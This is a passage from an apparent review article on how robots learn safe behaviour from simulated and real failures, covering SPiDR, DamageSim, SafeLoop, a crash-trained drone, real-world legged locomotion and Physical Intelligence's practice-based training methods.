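As and colleagues trained policies only in simulation and then tried them on two machines. The first was a fast remote-controlled car, which had to reach a target without hitting obstacles or leaving its area. Harder collisions had a higher safety cost. The second was the Go1, a four-legged robot made by Unitree, which had to follow commands to walk and turn. Its safety cost was 1 whenever a joint entered the outer quarter of its range, since extreme leg movements can make the legs collide, causing a fall or damage. The robot could break its limit many times without falling.

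In five trials with the car and ten with the Go1, SPiDR kept the average cost within the limit. Ordinary domain randomization met the limit in simulation but far exceeded it on both machines. It also did worse at the car's task, because the car often overshot the target. On the Go1, the two methods received about the same reward.

With SPiDR, the Go1 completed every trial without falling. With an earlier method called RAMU, it followed the commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest. As and colleagues think RAMU failed mainly because it trained in a single simulator, so the comparison is probably stronger evidence for domain randomization than for SPiDR's added cost term. Ten trials is also a small sample, since a robot that falls in a quarter of its trials has about a 6% chance of completing ten without a fall.

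The researchers also used the real machines to choose λ. They recommend starting with a large value, which makes the policy very cautious, and lowering it until the cost measured on the real robot comes close to the limit. If the first value is large enough, the robot stays within its limit throughout, and engineers use the real runs only to improve its performance. But the engineers have to judge beforehand what value is large enough, which depends on how far they trust the simulator.

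#### What the guarantee assumes

SPiDR's guarantee holds only if the added penalty is at least as large as the error it represents. To show that the variance can meet this condition, As and colleagues assume that the real result of each action is close to the randomized simulators' combined predictions and, at a minimum, possible under them. They also assume that the predictions always vary somewhat. If every simulator makes the same mistake, the variance is close to zero, so training adds almost no penalty for that mistake.

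The assumption is less strict than it may seem because it concerns the results of actions, not their causes. A weak motor and a slippery floor can both leave a leg short of where it should be, so a policy trained with varying motor strength may also be ready for some slippery floors. As and colleagues tested SPiDR on six simulated tasks, each with something that training had left out or held constant, such as friction or the length of a pole. SPiDR met the limit in all six, while ordinary domain randomization met it in none.

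One of these tasks used a simulated car. The training simulator left out the forces between the tyres and the ground, but the test included them. The researchers tried to make ordinary domain randomization safe by widening the range of a throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the car still broke its limit. SPiDR's caution made up for the missing tyre forces, although it is not guaranteed to do so for every missing effect.

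This caution may also lead the policy to avoid actions that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation, much as the newborn goats refused to walk on glass that would have held them.

### How much real experience goes into a simulator

A policy trained without real data still relies on its designers' measurements. Designers have to weigh the robot's parts, time its motors and choose plausible ranges for friction. The robot hands in Tian and colleagues' study learned from recordings of people, so they benefited from human experience with real objects before touching any.

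Engineers often use real runs to correct the simulator. In *system identification*, they adjust values such as friction and delay until simulated movements match recorded ones. If no values give a good match, they can train a network to predict the remaining error and add its output to the simulator's. Aljalbout and colleagues cite one such network, which corrects the simulated forces on a fast-flying quadrotor.

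Engineers can check a simulator with a simple measure called *offline replay error*. They record the commands and movements of a real robot, send the same commands to the simulated one, and calculate the average squared distance between the two paths. A large error means the simulator is wrong for this kind of movement.

None of these methods requires the robot to fall, but a recording tests the simulator only in situations the robot went through. An hour of steady walking may confirm the simulated friction and weight, but it barely tests how the simulator handles a robot leaning 30 degrees on one foot. The simulation has to be accurate there for the policy to learn to recover. Engineers can collect data on these leans without damage by pushing a robot that hangs in a harness, though some of those pushes would still count as real failures.

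Real failures also tend to happen when engineers test the trained policy. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend trying each policy on the real robot, adjusting the simulator based on how it performed, and training again. The falls under RAMU and the 57 unsuccessful trials with the robot hands happened in such tests. Developers could learn from these failures, although the policies did not. A claim that a robot learned from simulated failure alone therefore usually describes how its final policy was trained, and does not show that the project had no accidents.

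Such failures are far fewer than a robot would need to learn from scratch, and engineers can keep them mild. For example, running a new policy at low speed reduces the effect of simulator errors and makes collisions less violent.

### Hazards that nobody modelled

A successful transfer shows that the policy can handle the differences between the simulator and the place where engineers tested it. It is much weaker evidence that the policy can handle hazards absent from both. If engineers train a robot in thousands of simulated homes without glass doors, then test it in a laboratory that also has none, the robot may complete every trial and still walk into a glass door later.

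Domain randomization would not help here, because changing the colour of the walls and the friction of the floor never produces a glass door. SPiDR might not help either. If the doorway looks open to the robot's camera, every simulator will predict that the robot can walk through, and their agreement will make a dangerous action look safe. Engineers can add glass doors if they think of them, but they cannot use the simulator to find hazards they forgot to include.

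Human behavior is an especially large omission from simulation. A simulated person who follows a fixed path never grabs the robot's leg or leaves a toy behind it on the stairs.

Short tests can miss even the hazards that engineers modeled. Researchers usually report a success rate, but Aljalbout and colleagues warn that two policies with the same rate can fail in very different ways, some of them critical. For a walking robot, the number of falls per hour or per kilometre would be more informative. A robot that falls once in every ten hours of walking has about a 98% chance of not falling during a ten-minute demonstration. If it walked two hours a day in a home, it would fall about six times a month.

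## Simulating damage to objects

A simulator can reproduce how a cup moves, but in most simulators no amount of force damages the cup. If the gripper closes much too hard, the cup keeps its shape, the robot puts it on the shelf, and the program counts a success. Training therefore does nothing to discourage the robot from gripping too hard. It does discourage falling, because a robot that falls in simulation can't walk any further and so earns less reward.

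*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that most benchmarks for handling objects measure whether a robot finishes a task but do not monitor safety while it works. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on long manipulation tasks, also found a shortage of safety benchmarks.

*OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) tries to fill this gap with DamageSim, a program that adds a measure of damage to existing simulators. The paper also introduces 32 household tasks, 17 in the simulator OmniGibson and 15 in the simulator RoboCasa. Most of the tasks can be done either quickly, at the risk of damage, or more carefully.

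### A health value for each object

DamageSim gives every object a *health* value that starts at 100 and reaches 0 when the object is completely damaged. If an object has several parts, such as a cabinet with a drawer, each part has its own value and the object's health is the lowest of these values. The robot has a health value too. At each simulation step, DamageSim calculates the damage from force, heat and liquid, then subtracts it from the health values.

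Mechanical damage depends on the forces at the points where something touches the object. DamageSim splits each force into a part along the direction in which the object is accelerating and a part at right angles to it. *F*<sub>∥</sub> is the total size of the parts along that direction, and is large when the object is hit or dropped. *F*<sub>⊥</sub> is the total size of the parts at right angles, and is large when something squeezes an object that cannot move away. The load on the object is

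load = α*F*<sub>∥</sub> + β*F*<sub>⊥</sub>

where α and β set how much each kind of force matters for that object. A paper cup survives a drop better than a squeeze, so its β should be larger than its α. The damage in one step is

damage = Λ × max(load − *E*, 0)

Here *E* is the threshold below which the load does no harm, and the scale factor Λ sets how much health the object loses for each unit of load above *E*.

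Suppose a gripper holds an egg between two fingers that each press with 20 newtons. The forces cancel, so the egg stays still, but DamageSim adds their sizes and gets a load of 40. The gripper then holds the rim of a steel pan the same way. The published parameter list includes neither object, so the thresholds and scale factors below are invented, with α and β both set to 1.

| Object | Threshold *E* | Scale Λ | Load | Damage per step | Health after four steps |
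|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egg | 25 | 2 | 40 | 2 × (40 − 25) = 30 | 0 |
| Steel pan | 500 | 0.1 | 40 | 0 | 100 |

If each finger pressed with only 12 newtons, the load would be 24 newtons and the egg would lose no health, however long the robot held it.

In the published settings, some fragile objects break almost at once. A wineglass has a threshold of 15 and a scale factor of 100, so a load of 16 destroys it in one step. Sturdier objects wear down gradually. The formula subtracts damage once per step, so a steady push does twice as much damage to them in a simulator that takes steps half as long, unless engineers also halve the scale factor.

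DamageSim calculates heat and liquid damage in a similar way, but only in OmniGibson, which simulates both. An object loses health for every degree above its upper temperature limit or below its lower one. The robot's upper limit is 40 degrees and its scale factor is 1, so at 45 degrees it loses 5 points per step. For liquid, DamageSim counts the simulated water particles touching each part. A laptop can take 20 particles without damage and loses 5 points per step for each additional one, so 24 particles would ruin it in five steps.

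An object's health value does not change how it behaves in the simulator. A glass with a health of 0 still stands on the table in one piece. The robot can therefore learn to avoid breaking glasses, but not to keep away from the shards.

### Training with simulated damage

In *imitation learning*, people show a robot how to do a task, often by operating it remotely, and a policy learns to copy them. Someone operating a simulated robot can easily break things without noticing, so DamageSim displays a health bar for each object and can tint damaged objects red. The bars also show damage to objects outside the camera's view, such as a bottle that has fallen behind the furniture.

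Balaji and colleagues had people demonstrate five tasks, half the time with health bars and half without. They trained policies on different selections of these demonstrations and tested each policy in 30 simulated runs per task. A run counted as safe if the robot completed the task and every object's health stayed above 95. The policy trained on all the demonstrations wiped the countertop in every run, but only 35% of those runs were safe. Using only demonstrations made with health bars, or discarding those in which an object's health fell below 95, made safe runs much more common across the five tasks and lowered the completion rate only slightly.

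The simulated damage helps people decide which demonstrations to keep. The policy copies only the careful ones, so it has no failures to learn from.

In reinforcement learning, the policy can learn directly from damage. The researchers trained a simulated robot to place a plate on a counter and rewarded it for bringing the plate closer to the counter. With this reward alone, the robot learned to drop the plate because that was fastest, and almost none of its runs were safe. When they also subtracted points for damage, more than 80% of runs were safe. Dropping a plate saves time, unlike falling while walking, so the reward needs a separate penalty to discourage it.

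The researchers also retrained policies that had first learned from demonstrations. For a policy that moved a cup of water near electrical equipment, safe runs rose from 20% to 100%. For another that put a cereal box on a shelf among fragile objects, they rose only from 13% to 33%, so it still failed or caused damage in two thirds of its runs.

### How existing models score

A *vision-language-action model* is a large network, usually pretrained on images and text, that outputs robot actions. Balaji and colleagues tested one such model, NVIDIA's GR00T, on eight tasks without training it further. GR00T opened a microwave door in 92% of attempts, but did so without damage in only 4%. It ignited wood in 60% of attempts, but never safely. Averaged across the eight tasks, it succeeded in 60% of attempts and succeeded without damage in 11%.

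The damage in these runs was often severe. In the microwave door task, average health was about 34 out of 100. When the robot had to move an item from the counter into the microwave, it succeeded in 20% of attempts and caused no damage in those, but average health across all attempts was only 29. The failed attempts must have done a lot of harm, which the rate of safe completion does not measure.

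The researchers also tested π0, a model from Levine's company Physical Intelligence, on four of the RoboCasa tasks. It completed 17.5% of attempts, none of them safely. Both models are now fairly old, since the GR00T paper dates from March 2025 and π0 is older.

Peng and colleagues tested several models, including the newer π0.5, in more than 23,000 simulated runs. Their software checks each run against written rules instead of using health values. A robot can break a rule by spilling, tipping something over, colliding or doing steps in the wrong order. Between 6% and 21% of successful runs broke a rule, depending on the model. By comparison, about 80% of GR00T's successful runs on the OopsieVerse tasks caused damage. The models, tasks and definitions of harm all differ, and the figures cannot show how much each difference contributes.

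A robot can also look safe because it does very little. Without extra training, the models in Peng and colleagues' tests seemed safe in 78% to 83% of runs. But in many of these runs they never touched a relevant object, and when they did, they broke a rule 30% to 54% of the time. After training on safe demonstrations, π0.5 handled objects in 84% of runs, up from 41%, and broke a rule in 21% of those runs, down from 54%. Its overall rate of rule-breaking fell only from about 22% to 18%, because it handled objects about twice as often.

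### Forty trials on a real arm

Balaji and colleagues tested whether caution learned in simulation carries over to the real world by giving a physical Franka robot arm two tasks: putting a cereal box on a shelf that also held fragile objects, and pouring water into a cup near a laptop. They compared policies trained on demonstrations filtered for damage with policies trained on demonstrations made without health bars. Each method had ten trials per task.

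| Result in 20 trials | Filtered for damage | Made without health bars |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 15 | 14 |
| Completed it safely | 13 | 1 |
| Behaved unsafely | 3 | 15 |

If both methods were equally unsafe, a difference this large would occur by chance only about once in 3,000 such experiments, so the filtering very probably helped. But with three unsafe trials out of 20, the filtered policies' true rate of unsafe trials could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. The test also seems to have used only one trained policy per method and task, and another round of training might have produced better or worse ones.

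A real bottle has no health value, so the researchers judged damage by eye. They counted a trial as unsafe if, for example, the robot toppled a fragile object or spilled water on the laptop. Most people would agree on whether a bottle fell over but might disagree about whether a light knock was unsafe. The researchers do not report hiding from the judges which policy was running, so the judges' expectations could have affected close cases. They could also have missed damage with no visible sign, such as a hairline crack or a strained motor.

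Balaji and colleagues report on their website that the robot trained on filtered demonstrations kept the water further from the laptop, and made room on the shelf by pushing a box of crackers instead of glass bottles. However, the policies received the positions of the objects directly instead of camera images, so the test does not show that the robot could have recognised a fragile object by looking at it.

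### Backing away before an accident

Simulated accidents can also teach a robot when to stop and try again. *SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added two components to existing vision-language-action models without changing the models themselves.

The first component, a risk predictor, uses recent camera images, the robot's joint positions and the next planned action to estimate how likely an accident is and how soon it would happen. It makes separate estimates for the robot's body, which might collide, get stuck or flail, and for objects, which the robot might drop or knock over. The second component, the decider, uses these four numbers about once a second to choose whether to let the robot carry on, save the arm's current position as a safe one, or move the arm back to a saved position.

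After the arm moves back, the vision-language-action model plans again. It chooses its actions partly at random, so the second attempt may go differently. When π0 ran alone in simulation, 20.8% of runs included an accident to the robot's body. Choosing a new action without moving back reduced this to 16.6%, while the full method, which moves the arm back first, reduced it to 5.2%. When the robot stopped for good at every warning, it almost never finished a task.

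The decider was trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where software could detect every collision and drop. Across 24 simulated tasks, SafeLoop reduced the share of π0's runs that included an accident to an object from 30.2% to 6.8%. The robot still completed about 59% of its runs.

Lou and colleagues then tried SafeLoop on real robot arms that folded cloth, stacked cups and put a toy in a drawer, with 25 runs per task. They used the decider unchanged, but first trained the risk predictor further on labelled images from the real robot. On average, hazards fell by about 78%, and the robot completed its tasks about as often as before.

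The robot could learn how to respond to a risk from simulated failures alone, because the four numbers mean the same thing in simulation and in reality, but it needed real experience to recognise a risk in a real camera image. That experience probably included some mishaps, since the predictor has to learn what a real scene looks like just before something goes wrong. Lou and colleagues note that each new type of hazard needs its own labelled examples. However, many of these examples need not be real failures, since a dropped toy does no harm.

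SafeLoop has no measure of how serious an accident is, so it counts a dropped sponge the same as a dropped wineglass. Moving the arm back restores only the arm's position, so a glass that has already broken stays broken.

### Failures that simulation and reality share

A correction learned in simulation will help a real robot only if the simulated and real robots make similar mistakes. Kim, Saito and colleagues (2026) tried to ensure this in *Object-Centric Residual RL for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real VLA Enhancement*. They recorded 30 demonstrations of each of five tasks by operating a real arm remotely, then replayed the same movements in a simulator. They trained one copy of GR00T on the real recordings and another on the simulated ones.

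The two copies made the same typical mistakes. They hovered above a cube and missed it, stopped short of the target or pushed a drawer at the wrong angle. They also succeeded about equally often, in 38% of simulated trials and 42% of real ones.

The researchers then trained a small policy, entirely in simulation, to correct the model's actions. For example, it pushes the gripper further down when the gripper hovers over a cube. When they added this policy to the real robot without further training, the robot succeeded in 76 of 100 trials, up from 42. In simulation, the success rate rose to 86%. Some of the real robot's remaining failures occurred because the object-tracking software lost track of a cube behind the gripper or followed a reflection on the table.

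This is good evidence that a robot can learn to correct real mistakes by practising on simulated ones, at least when both copies of the model learn from the same demonstrations. But the mistakes were mostly missed grasps and badly aimed pushes, and the researchers did not measure damage. Corrections for excessive force may not transfer as well. Kim and colleagues left contact forces out of the correcting policy's inputs because simulators model them too inaccurately. DamageSim calculates mechanical damage from contact forces, so if the simulated forces are too low, a policy can learn a grip that is harmless in simulation but breaks a real egg.

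Peng and colleagues also ran some of their tasks on a real arm and found only partial agreement with the simulation. They conclude that simulation is a useful but imperfect guide to real safety problems.

### Where the thresholds come from

One objection to simulating damage is that a person still has to choose what counts as damage and how much force causes it. The robot then learns the designer's assumptions, such as how much force breaks an egg, and these may be wrong.

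Choosing what counts as damage is a value judgement, and someone has to make it whether a robot learns from real failures or simulated ones. A real robot that cracks an egg learns nothing from the accident unless somebody has decided that cracked eggs are bad and given the robot a way to detect them. In either case, designers can leave out kinds of damage. DamageSim covers force, heat and liquid but not dirt, so it would miss the dirty plate in Levine's example.

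Breaking real eggs can show how much force it takes to break one. Balaji and colleagues set their damage parameters by hand, based on how materials fail under load, and do not report breaking any objects to measure them. They advise users to start from the values for a similar object and adjust them until they work well. Their stated aim is a reasonable stand-in for unsafe contact, and they suggest that language and vision models could eventually supply the values.

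Some of the published values look doubtful. A beer bottle and a wineglass both have a threshold of 15, while a wine bottle has a threshold of 50. For the robot, DamageSim divides the force of an impact by 100 and sets the threshold at 70, so a blow of up to 7,000 newtons does not reduce the robot's health. A robot trained with these settings would get almost no signal that it was damaging its own arm when it hit something sturdy.

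Game developers face a similar choice. Epic Games' documentation page *Chaos EDamageEvaluationModel* describes two ways to decide when an object breaks. Developers can set the thresholds themselves, which is simple but may be unrealistic and need more adjustment. Or the software can calculate the thresholds from the material's strength and the area over which the pieces join, which is just as fast and more realistic.

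Engineers usually find out how strong a material is by testing samples until they break, so thresholds based on material strength come from real breakage, but no robot has to cause it. Suppose an engineer does the same with 30 eggs and finds that they break at an average load of 35, measured the way DamageSim measures it, with a standard deviation of 5. A threshold of 25 is two standard deviations below the average, so only about 2% of eggs should be weaker than that. Every robot of that model can use the result of this one test.

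For many tasks, a rough guess at the force that breaks an object is good enough. If an egg weighs 0.6 newtons and the coefficient of friction is 0.5, two fingers can hold it with a load of only 1.2 newtons. A guessed threshold of 10 newtons would be far too low, but the robot could still learn to lift eggs without breaking them. A guess of 50 would be dangerous, because the robot would face no penalty for squeezing hard enough to break most eggs. Engineers who are unsure can choose a low value or vary the threshold during training, as domain randomization does with friction.

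The tests on the real arm did not depend on exact thresholds either. To push the crackers instead of the bottles, the robot needed demonstrations filtered by a model that treats glass as more fragile than cardboard. The actual breaking force would have mattered more in the egg task, which the researchers did not try on the real arm.

Accurate thresholds matter most when a task takes almost enough force to cause damage. Pulling open a jammed drawer may take 80 newtons, and the handle may come off at 100. If the engineer guesses that the handle comes off at 60, the robot will learn to leave the drawer shut, and if the engineer guesses 150, the robot may pull the handle off. To set the threshold accurately, somebody has to measure how much force the handle can take, probably by breaking one like it.

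## Learning from real failures

Some researchers have let robots fail at their tasks and learn from the results, instead of breaking objects on a bench themselves. They usually protected the robot or chose tasks in which a mistake does little damage.

### A drone that crashed 11,500 times

For *Learning to Fly by Crashing* (Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta, 2017), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University flew a hobby drone into things 11,500 times in 20 indoor places. The drone flew for more than 40 hours and crashed about once every 13 seconds. A hull shielded the rotors. Gandhi and colleagues call the cost of even a catastrophic failure negligible because hulls are cheap and easy to replace, but they do not report how many they replaced.

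The drone picked a random direction and flew straight until it hit something. It then returned to its starting point and picked another direction, repeating this until a collision left it unable to recover. Its accelerometer recorded the moment of each impact. Software labelled the images from the start of each flight as safe and those from just before the impact as unsafe, and ignored those in between. The camera produced 30 images a second, so each crash supplied many examples without hand labelling, although images taken so close together look similar.

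A network learned from these images to estimate whether it was safe to fly straight ahead. To steer, the drone ran the network separately on the left and right parts of the image and turned towards the side that looked safer. The researchers then let the drone fly this way and added the crashes it still had to the training data.

They compared the drone with three alternatives: flying straight in the best available direction, steering with a network that estimates depth from a single image, and a person with a joystick who saw only the drone's camera image. Each made five flights in each of six places. The table gives the average distance in metres before a flight ended because the drone collided with something or was circling on the spot.

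| Place | Straight line | Depth network | Trained on crashes | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with glass doors | 3.3 | 3.1 | 27.9 | 84.0 |
| Office floor (also used in training) | 6.2 | 14.0 | 54.0 | 99.9 |
| Building entrance (also used in training) | 2.7 | 13.4 | 42.3 | 119.6 |
| Hall with right-angle turns | 4.2 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 70.6 |
| Narrow hallway | 6.2 | 24.9 | 115.2 | 95.7 |
| Narrow hallway with chairs | 2.7 | 25.5 | 86.9 | 69.3 |

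The drone trained on crashes flew two to nine times as far as the one with the depth network, and farther than people piloting it did in the narrow hallway. But its flights lasted less than a minute on average in the corridor with glass doors and the hall with right-angle turns.

The depth network tended to mistake glass for open space. The other drone had hit glass during training, and Gandhi and colleagues think it may have learned to recognise signs of glass. Its crashes were random, so the training included this hazard without anyone having to think of it.

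A crash also provides more information than a label of "near" or "far" can capture. *Collision Replay* (2021) compares a network that predicts how many steps remain before a collision with one trained only to label images as near or far. The first was slightly better even at telling near from far, scoring 0.66 out of 1 compared with 0.62 when near meant within eight steps.

None of this shows that the drone had to crash. Sadeghi and Levine had trained a drone on simulated crashes, and Gandhi and colleagues criticised its tests for taking place mostly in empty corridors. But they did not fly that drone's policy in their own cluttered test sites, or find out what the same effort would have achieved if put into better simulated rooms. They also did not try a drone that stopped just short of obstacles. A distance sensor could have labelled images of a plain wall without a crash, though such sensors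 work poorly on glass.

### Learning to walk outdoors in 20 minutes

In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) trained the A1, a four-legged robot made by Unitree, entirely on real experience. After about a minute of random movements, the training procedure updated the robot's policy after every action, 20 times a second. In each of four runs on a foam-covered floor, the robot learned to walk within about 20 minutes. It took about as long on a memory foam mattress, deep bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail, with separate training on each.

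After five minutes on the foam floor, the robot could inch forward. After ten, it took large steps but could not keep its balance. After fifteen, it moved more cautiously and stayed upright.

Several measures protected the robot. It had a printed shell, and foam tiles covered the hard indoor floor. Each joint could move only within a limited range around a standing pose. An attempt ended when the robot tilted by more than 30 degrees, and a separate policy from earlier work then stood it up. The joint limits also made learning possible, since a simulated robot without them made no progress. Smith and colleagues had used simulation to choose these settings, so simulated failures contributed to the project even though the policy did not train on them.

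Real failures still exposed some mistakes in the design. The standing pose the researchers had used in simulation led to more failures on the real robot, so they changed it. They had also rewarded the robot for speed in whatever direction its body faced. A robot pitching onto its head moves quickly in that direction, so the robot learned to dive. The researchers fixed this by measuring speed along the ground. A simulated robot might have learned the same trick, so discovering it may not have required a real fall.

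Real training was not faster than simulation. Smith and colleagues cite another team that trained a simulated ANYmal in the same 20 minutes, with its many copies collecting 80 hours of experience. The advantage of real training was that nobody had to model bark mulch. But Smith and colleagues did not test whether a robot trained on the lawn could also walk on the trail, or how it would compare with one trained in simulation on many surfaces.

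### How a failed attempt becomes a training signal

Making an espresso takes many steps, and a label of success or failure at the end does not show which step went wrong. Physical Intelligence developed a method called RECAP to deal with this problem. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how RECAP improves a vision-language-action model.

The company first trains the model on demonstrations. The robot then attempts the task, and a person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, an operator takes over remotely to correct a mistake.

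A second network, called a *value function*, learns to estimate from camera images how well an attempt is going. The robot loses 1 point at every time step and a large fixed number of points if the attempt fails. The value *V* is the total the network expects from now on, so it drops when a mistake will take time to fix or will probably end in failure. The method scores each action by its *advantage*. This compares the value now with the value 50 steps later, which is one second:

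advantage = *V*(after 50 steps) − *V*(now) − 50

Suppose a robot is one minute from finishing an espresso. One minute is 3,000 steps, so *V* is −3,000. If *V* is −2,900 a second later, the advantage is −2,900 + 3,000 − 50 = 50, because the robot made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps. If the robot instead knocks the filter holder askew during that second and *V* falls to −4,000, the advantage is −1,050.

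Software labels an action as positive if its advantage is above a cut-off, and as negative otherwise. Amin and colleagues usually set the cut-off so that about 40% of the data from the robot's own attempts counts as positive. The operator's corrections always count as positive. The model trains on all the actions and their labels. When the robot performs a task, the model always receives the positive label, so it produces actions like the better ones it has seen.

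The robot can therefore still learn from a failed attempt, since many of its actions may have been good. The method also turns one label into thousands, because each step gets its own label and an espresso attempt can last 200 seconds, or 10,000 steps. This partly answers LeCun's objection that a reward carries very little information, although the labels' accuracy depends on the value function's estimates.

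### Gains over demonstrations alone

Amin and colleagues compared the final model with the same model trained only on demonstrations. The robot practised making espresso in 414 attempts on its own and 429 with corrections, and folding varied laundry in 450 attempts on its own and 287 with corrections. On both tasks, the practice more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

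After learning from demonstrations, the robot already succeeded most of the time at folding laundry limited to T-shirts and shorts. Two rounds of 300 attempts without corrections increased its completions per hour by about 50%. In box assembly, completions per hour fell after the first round of practice and doubled after the second.

The researchers also tried to remove a single fault. They laid out a T-shirt so that the robot often folded it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. According to the main text, this result came from the robot's own attempts alone, but an appendix also lists 658 corrected attempts, so it is unclear how much people helped.

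These comparisons show that practice helped, but not that it was the best use of the time. The model trained on demonstrations did not get equal extra hours of demonstrations, and the researchers did not try practice in simulation. The failures were also mild, such as spilled coffee and dropped filter holders. In the box task, the robot mostly failed by running out of time.

### Later models from the same company

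Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, leave the large model unchanged while the robot practises and train a small policy to adjust its actions in the hardest few seconds of a task. The small policy learns to choose actions *a* that minimise

−*Q*(*a*) + β‖*a* − *ã*‖²

Here *Q*(*a*) estimates how likely the action is to lead to success, with quicker success counting for more. The large model's suggestion is *ã*, and β sets how strongly the policy follows it. The policy therefore departs from the suggestion only when the expected benefit is large enough.

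The robot made 400 to 1,000 attempts per task, which produced between 15 minutes and five hours of data. Its success rate at driving in a small screw rose from 20% to 65%. For plugging in an Ethernet cable, Xu and colleagues also trained the large model on human corrections alone. That version succeeded about as often as the robot that practised, but it worked much more slowly.

The small policy also learned to keep pressing and wiggling the plug when it did not go in at once, a technique nobody had demonstrated. This saved time, but the reward depended only on whether the plug went in, so the robot would not learn to stop if the wiggling gradually loosened the socket.

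Prior knowledge reduced failures during practice. When the researchers did not give the small policy the large model's suggestion, it eventually performed just as well on the Ethernet task but failed much more often while learning.

Failures can also help train robots that did not make them. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained one general model on data that included failed attempts by earlier models. They labelled each attempt with its speed and a quality score from 1 to 5, and marked where the robot made mistakes. When the model runs, it is told to be fast, accurate and free of mistakes. They argue that without such labels, it would blend good and bad ways of doing the task. They report that, without further training, the model makes espresso about as well as specialised models that practised the task by reinforcement learning. These results come from Physical Intelligence's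 own tests.

### Starting in simulation and continuing on a real robot

A robot can make most of its mistakes in simulation and then continue learning on hardware. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) examines this approach in more than 100 real training runs. The robots were a Franka arm that had to lift a cube, a Go1 walking robot that had to follow steering commands, and a fast model car that had to park. The first author, Yarden As, also led the work on SPiDR.

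All three did well in simulation but worse in reality. The arm found the cube but often failed to grip it, and the car overshot its target. With ordinary settings, further training on the real robots was unstable and did not improve them, and sometimes made them worse.

A policy can lose skills it learned in simulation when training continues on the real robot. The problem comes from the *critic*, a network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. A critic trained in simulation overrates some actions on the real robot. Further training shifts the policy towards these actions, which take the robot into unfamiliar situations where the critic is even less accurate.

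As and colleagues found three ways to prevent this collapse. One was to keep old data, either from the simulator or from earlier real runs. At first, half of the training data was old, and this share gradually fell to zero. If no old data was available, the robot could instead run its simulation-trained policy unchanged for 5 to 20 attempts before training resumed. The Go1 and the car needed this to avoid a substantial drop in performance, but the arm did not.

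The third change was to update the policy only once for every 20 critic updates, and in smaller steps. Without this change, none of the three robots improved, even if they had first run the unchanged policy. If each update removed 10% of the critic's error, 90% of the error would remain to mislead the policy after one update, but only about 12% would remain after 20.

With these changes, the arm succeeded almost every time after about ten minutes of training, including reset time. A person still had to reset the robots between attempts.

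The collapse matters for safety because a robot that is safe when it arrives in a home could become unsafe as it learns there. Tangri and Calliess's method avoids this by testing a fixed policy before the robot uses it, whereas these robots used each new policy immediately.

### The missing comparison with more simulation

The Go1 had something left to learn from real training because As and colleagues had deliberately limited its simulated training to a narrow range of speeds. When they trained it on the full range with 8,192 varied simulated copies, it walked well on the real floor without further training. A policy trained with only 128 copies did about as well in simulation but was less stable on the real robot. For this task, more simulation could apparently replace real practice, so the Go1's improvement does not show that walking robots need real training.

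In the arm and car experiments, the researchers did not put equal effort into simulation and real practice. They could have measured the tyres more carefully, or made the simulated camera images more realistic, and then compared the result with ten minutes of real practice. Physical Intelligence's experiments include no simulation. Kim, Saito and colleagues trained a correcting policy in simulation that raised a real arm's success rate by 34 percentage points, while Xu and colleagues achieved a 45-point increase through real practice with the screw. But the tasks and starting models differ, so these numbers don't show which method is a better use of resources. A fair test would give both methods the same budget and try the resulting policies on the same real tasks.

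Such a test would also have to count the failures, the damage and the repair costs, which researchers rarely report. Of the robot experiments above, only the drone study gives a total number of failures, and none lists what broke or what the repairs cost. Amin and colleagues' robots needed at least some repairs, since they thank their technicians for maintaining and repairing them.

### Three uses of a real failure

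A real failure can reveal a hazard, help engineers estimate how likely it is, or help the robot correct a skill. These uses need different numbers of failures.

A single failure can reveal a hazard if someone investigates it. The diving robot showed Smith and colleagues what was wrong with their reward. The drone learned that glass was a hazard by crashing at random, but it could learn only about hazards present in the 20 places where it trained.

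To estimate how likely a failure is, engineers need runs that resemble ordinary use, including the ones where nothing goes wrong. The 11,500 crashes can't be used for this estimate, because the drone flew until it hit something. There can also be too few practice runs to show a rare failure. If a scalding happens once in every 1,000 attempts at espresso on average, the 843 practice attempts could easily have included no scaldings.

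Most of these experiments tested whether a robot could correct a skill, which usually takes many similar failures. These failures become harder to collect as the robot improves. A robot that fails 10% of the time produces 30 failures in 300 attempts. If it fails once in 1,000 attempts, collecting 30 failures takes 30,000 attempts. At 200 seconds each, one robot would have to run continuously for 69 days.

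### What follows for dangerous errors

Learning from repeated failure is therefore least suited to dangerous errors. It would be unjustifiable to allow 30 scaldings to improve the way a robot pours. A robot also should not work near people until such errors are very rare, and by then it will produce almost no examples to learn from.

The labels in these experiments also ignore how serious a failure is. RECAP subtracts the same fixed number of points for spilling coffee as for running out of time. If a robot swings a hot filter holder past somebody's face and then finishes on time, the attempt counts as a success. Engineers would need to label such near misses separately so that the robot could learn from the dangerous movement without injuring anyone.

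A human operator can take over before a robot's mistake causes harm, and Amin and colleagues point out that such corrections can show a policy how to avoid a catastrophic failure. This works only if the operator has time to step in. For falls, engineers can use automatic recovery controllers, which take over when the robot begins to lose its balance.

Engineers can also replace the dangerous part of a task with something harmless. A robot can practise pouring with cold water, which flows much like coffee, and improve through hundreds of spills. It will not learn that hot coffee burns people, but its designers already know this and can tell it to keep hot liquids away from people. The designers would still need long, supervised runs to estimate how often the robot spills in ordinary use.

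A substitute has to fail in the same way as what it replaces. A robot that practises with plastic cups may learn to grip harder than a glass can withstand.

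## Penalties, constraints and shields in place of failure

Engineers can also design a robot to avoid dangerous errors instead of waiting for it to learn from them. They can subtract reward for harm, limit what the robot may do, train a network to estimate risk, or let a second controller take over in an emergency. All of these methods need some information about the danger, but not always from an accident.

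### Penalties for harm

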